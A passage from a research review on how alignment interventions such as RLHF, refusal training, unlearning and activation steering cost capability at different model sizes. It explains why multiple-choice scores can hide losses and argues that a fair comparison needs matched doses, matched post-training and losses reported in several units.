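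They also unlearned real facts, such as the capitals of countries, from OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. The model's written answers to unrelated questions got worse, but its scores on small versions of MMLU and HellaSwag did not. Comparing model sizes using multiple-choice tests could therefore show no loss of capability at any size and hide a real difference between the models.

### A tax in small models and a bonus in large ones

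The best-known claim about size comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used RLHF to fine-tune models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models got considerably worse at standard language tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt included no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it included some. In the earlier Anthropic experiment with a long prompt of polite conversations, small models had similarly got worse and the largest two had improved.

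The bonus probably came at least partly from format. Worked examples show a model what kind of answer a test expects, and RLHF may teach the same thing. If the training had added knowledge or skill, we would expect some improvement even when the prompt included worked examples. It matters more that the larger models showed no loss, which suggests that a sufficiently large model can take on new dispositions and keep its existing abilities.

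Later results show that size alone doesn't guarantee a bonus. The reasoning models in the *Safety Tax* experiments have 32 billion parameters, between the two sizes for which Bai and colleagues found a bonus. They still lost 15 to 23 points on graduate-level science questions after training on one-line refusals, though that training was far narrower than RLHF on a wide range of helpful conversations. *RL's Razor* used comparable training across sizes and found that supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off between a new skill and old ones. Those models cover a narrower range of sizes than Bai and colleagues tested, and the result concerns skills, not dispositions.

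A brief search found no repetition of the 2022 comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, either in research papers or in system cards, the documents developers publish with new models. To calculate the tax at different model sizes, one needs scores for each model before and after its alignment training, on the same tests and with suitable prompts. Modern training makes the "before" score harder to define, because developers often mix training for mathematics and programming with training for safer behavior. A model may therefore be far more capable after this mixed training, even if the safety training did some harm.

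### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Starting scores can create an apparent effect of size without any difference in damage. Suppose an intervention lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5 on every question, in three models that differ only in how good they were at the start:

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20.6% | 9.4 | 13% |
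| 60% | 47.6% | 12.4 | 31% |
| 95% | 92.0% | 3.0 | 60% |

The strongest model looks four times as robust as the middle one when the loss is measured in points, but it had the largest relative increase in wrong answers. Large models often score close to the maximum on older benchmarks, so studies that report only points will tend to show smaller losses for larger models. Giving larger models harder questions would help, but the models would then be taking different tests. The simplest remedy is to report the loss in several units, as with behavioral gains.

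Doses are as hard to match across model sizes as across methods. This applies to low-rank adapters as well as steering coefficients. A rank of 16 is 0.7% of the width of Gemma-2-2B but only 0.2% of a width of 8,192, so the same rank restricts a larger model's training to a smaller share of the available directions. Developers also usually choose lower learning rates for larger models. The solution is again to compare capability costs at the same behavioral gain, and to tune the intervention equally carefully at each size.

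Post-training is the hardest of these to control with public models. Two chat models from different companies, or even from different generations of one family, may have had very different training in following instructions and refusing requests. If a larger model seems to lose little capability when it is made safer, it may have needed little change. The Pythia models avoid this problem because they had no such training, but they also have few dispositions of interest to change. A better experiment would take one such family, give every size the same post-training, and apply each intervention at several doses.

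Among the studies described so far, the largest model with both behavior and capability measured at several doses seems to be the 32-billion-parameter one in Zhu and Zhu's experiments with short steering prefixes. Hao and colleagues' sweep reaches 70 billion parameters, but they measured behavioral gain and coherence on different sets of questions, and MMLU at only one coefficient. The fine-tuning frontiers in *RL's Razor* go up to 14 billion parameters. Studies of unlearning and editing test several doses on models of up to about 8 billion parameters, but usually only a single setting on larger ones.

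Steering also works in much larger models. Billa cites 2026 Anthropic research that found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, and showed that they affect its behavior. Measuring a cost curve for that model would take little more than running capability tests at each steering coefficient, but it requires access to the model's activations, which outside researchers don't have.
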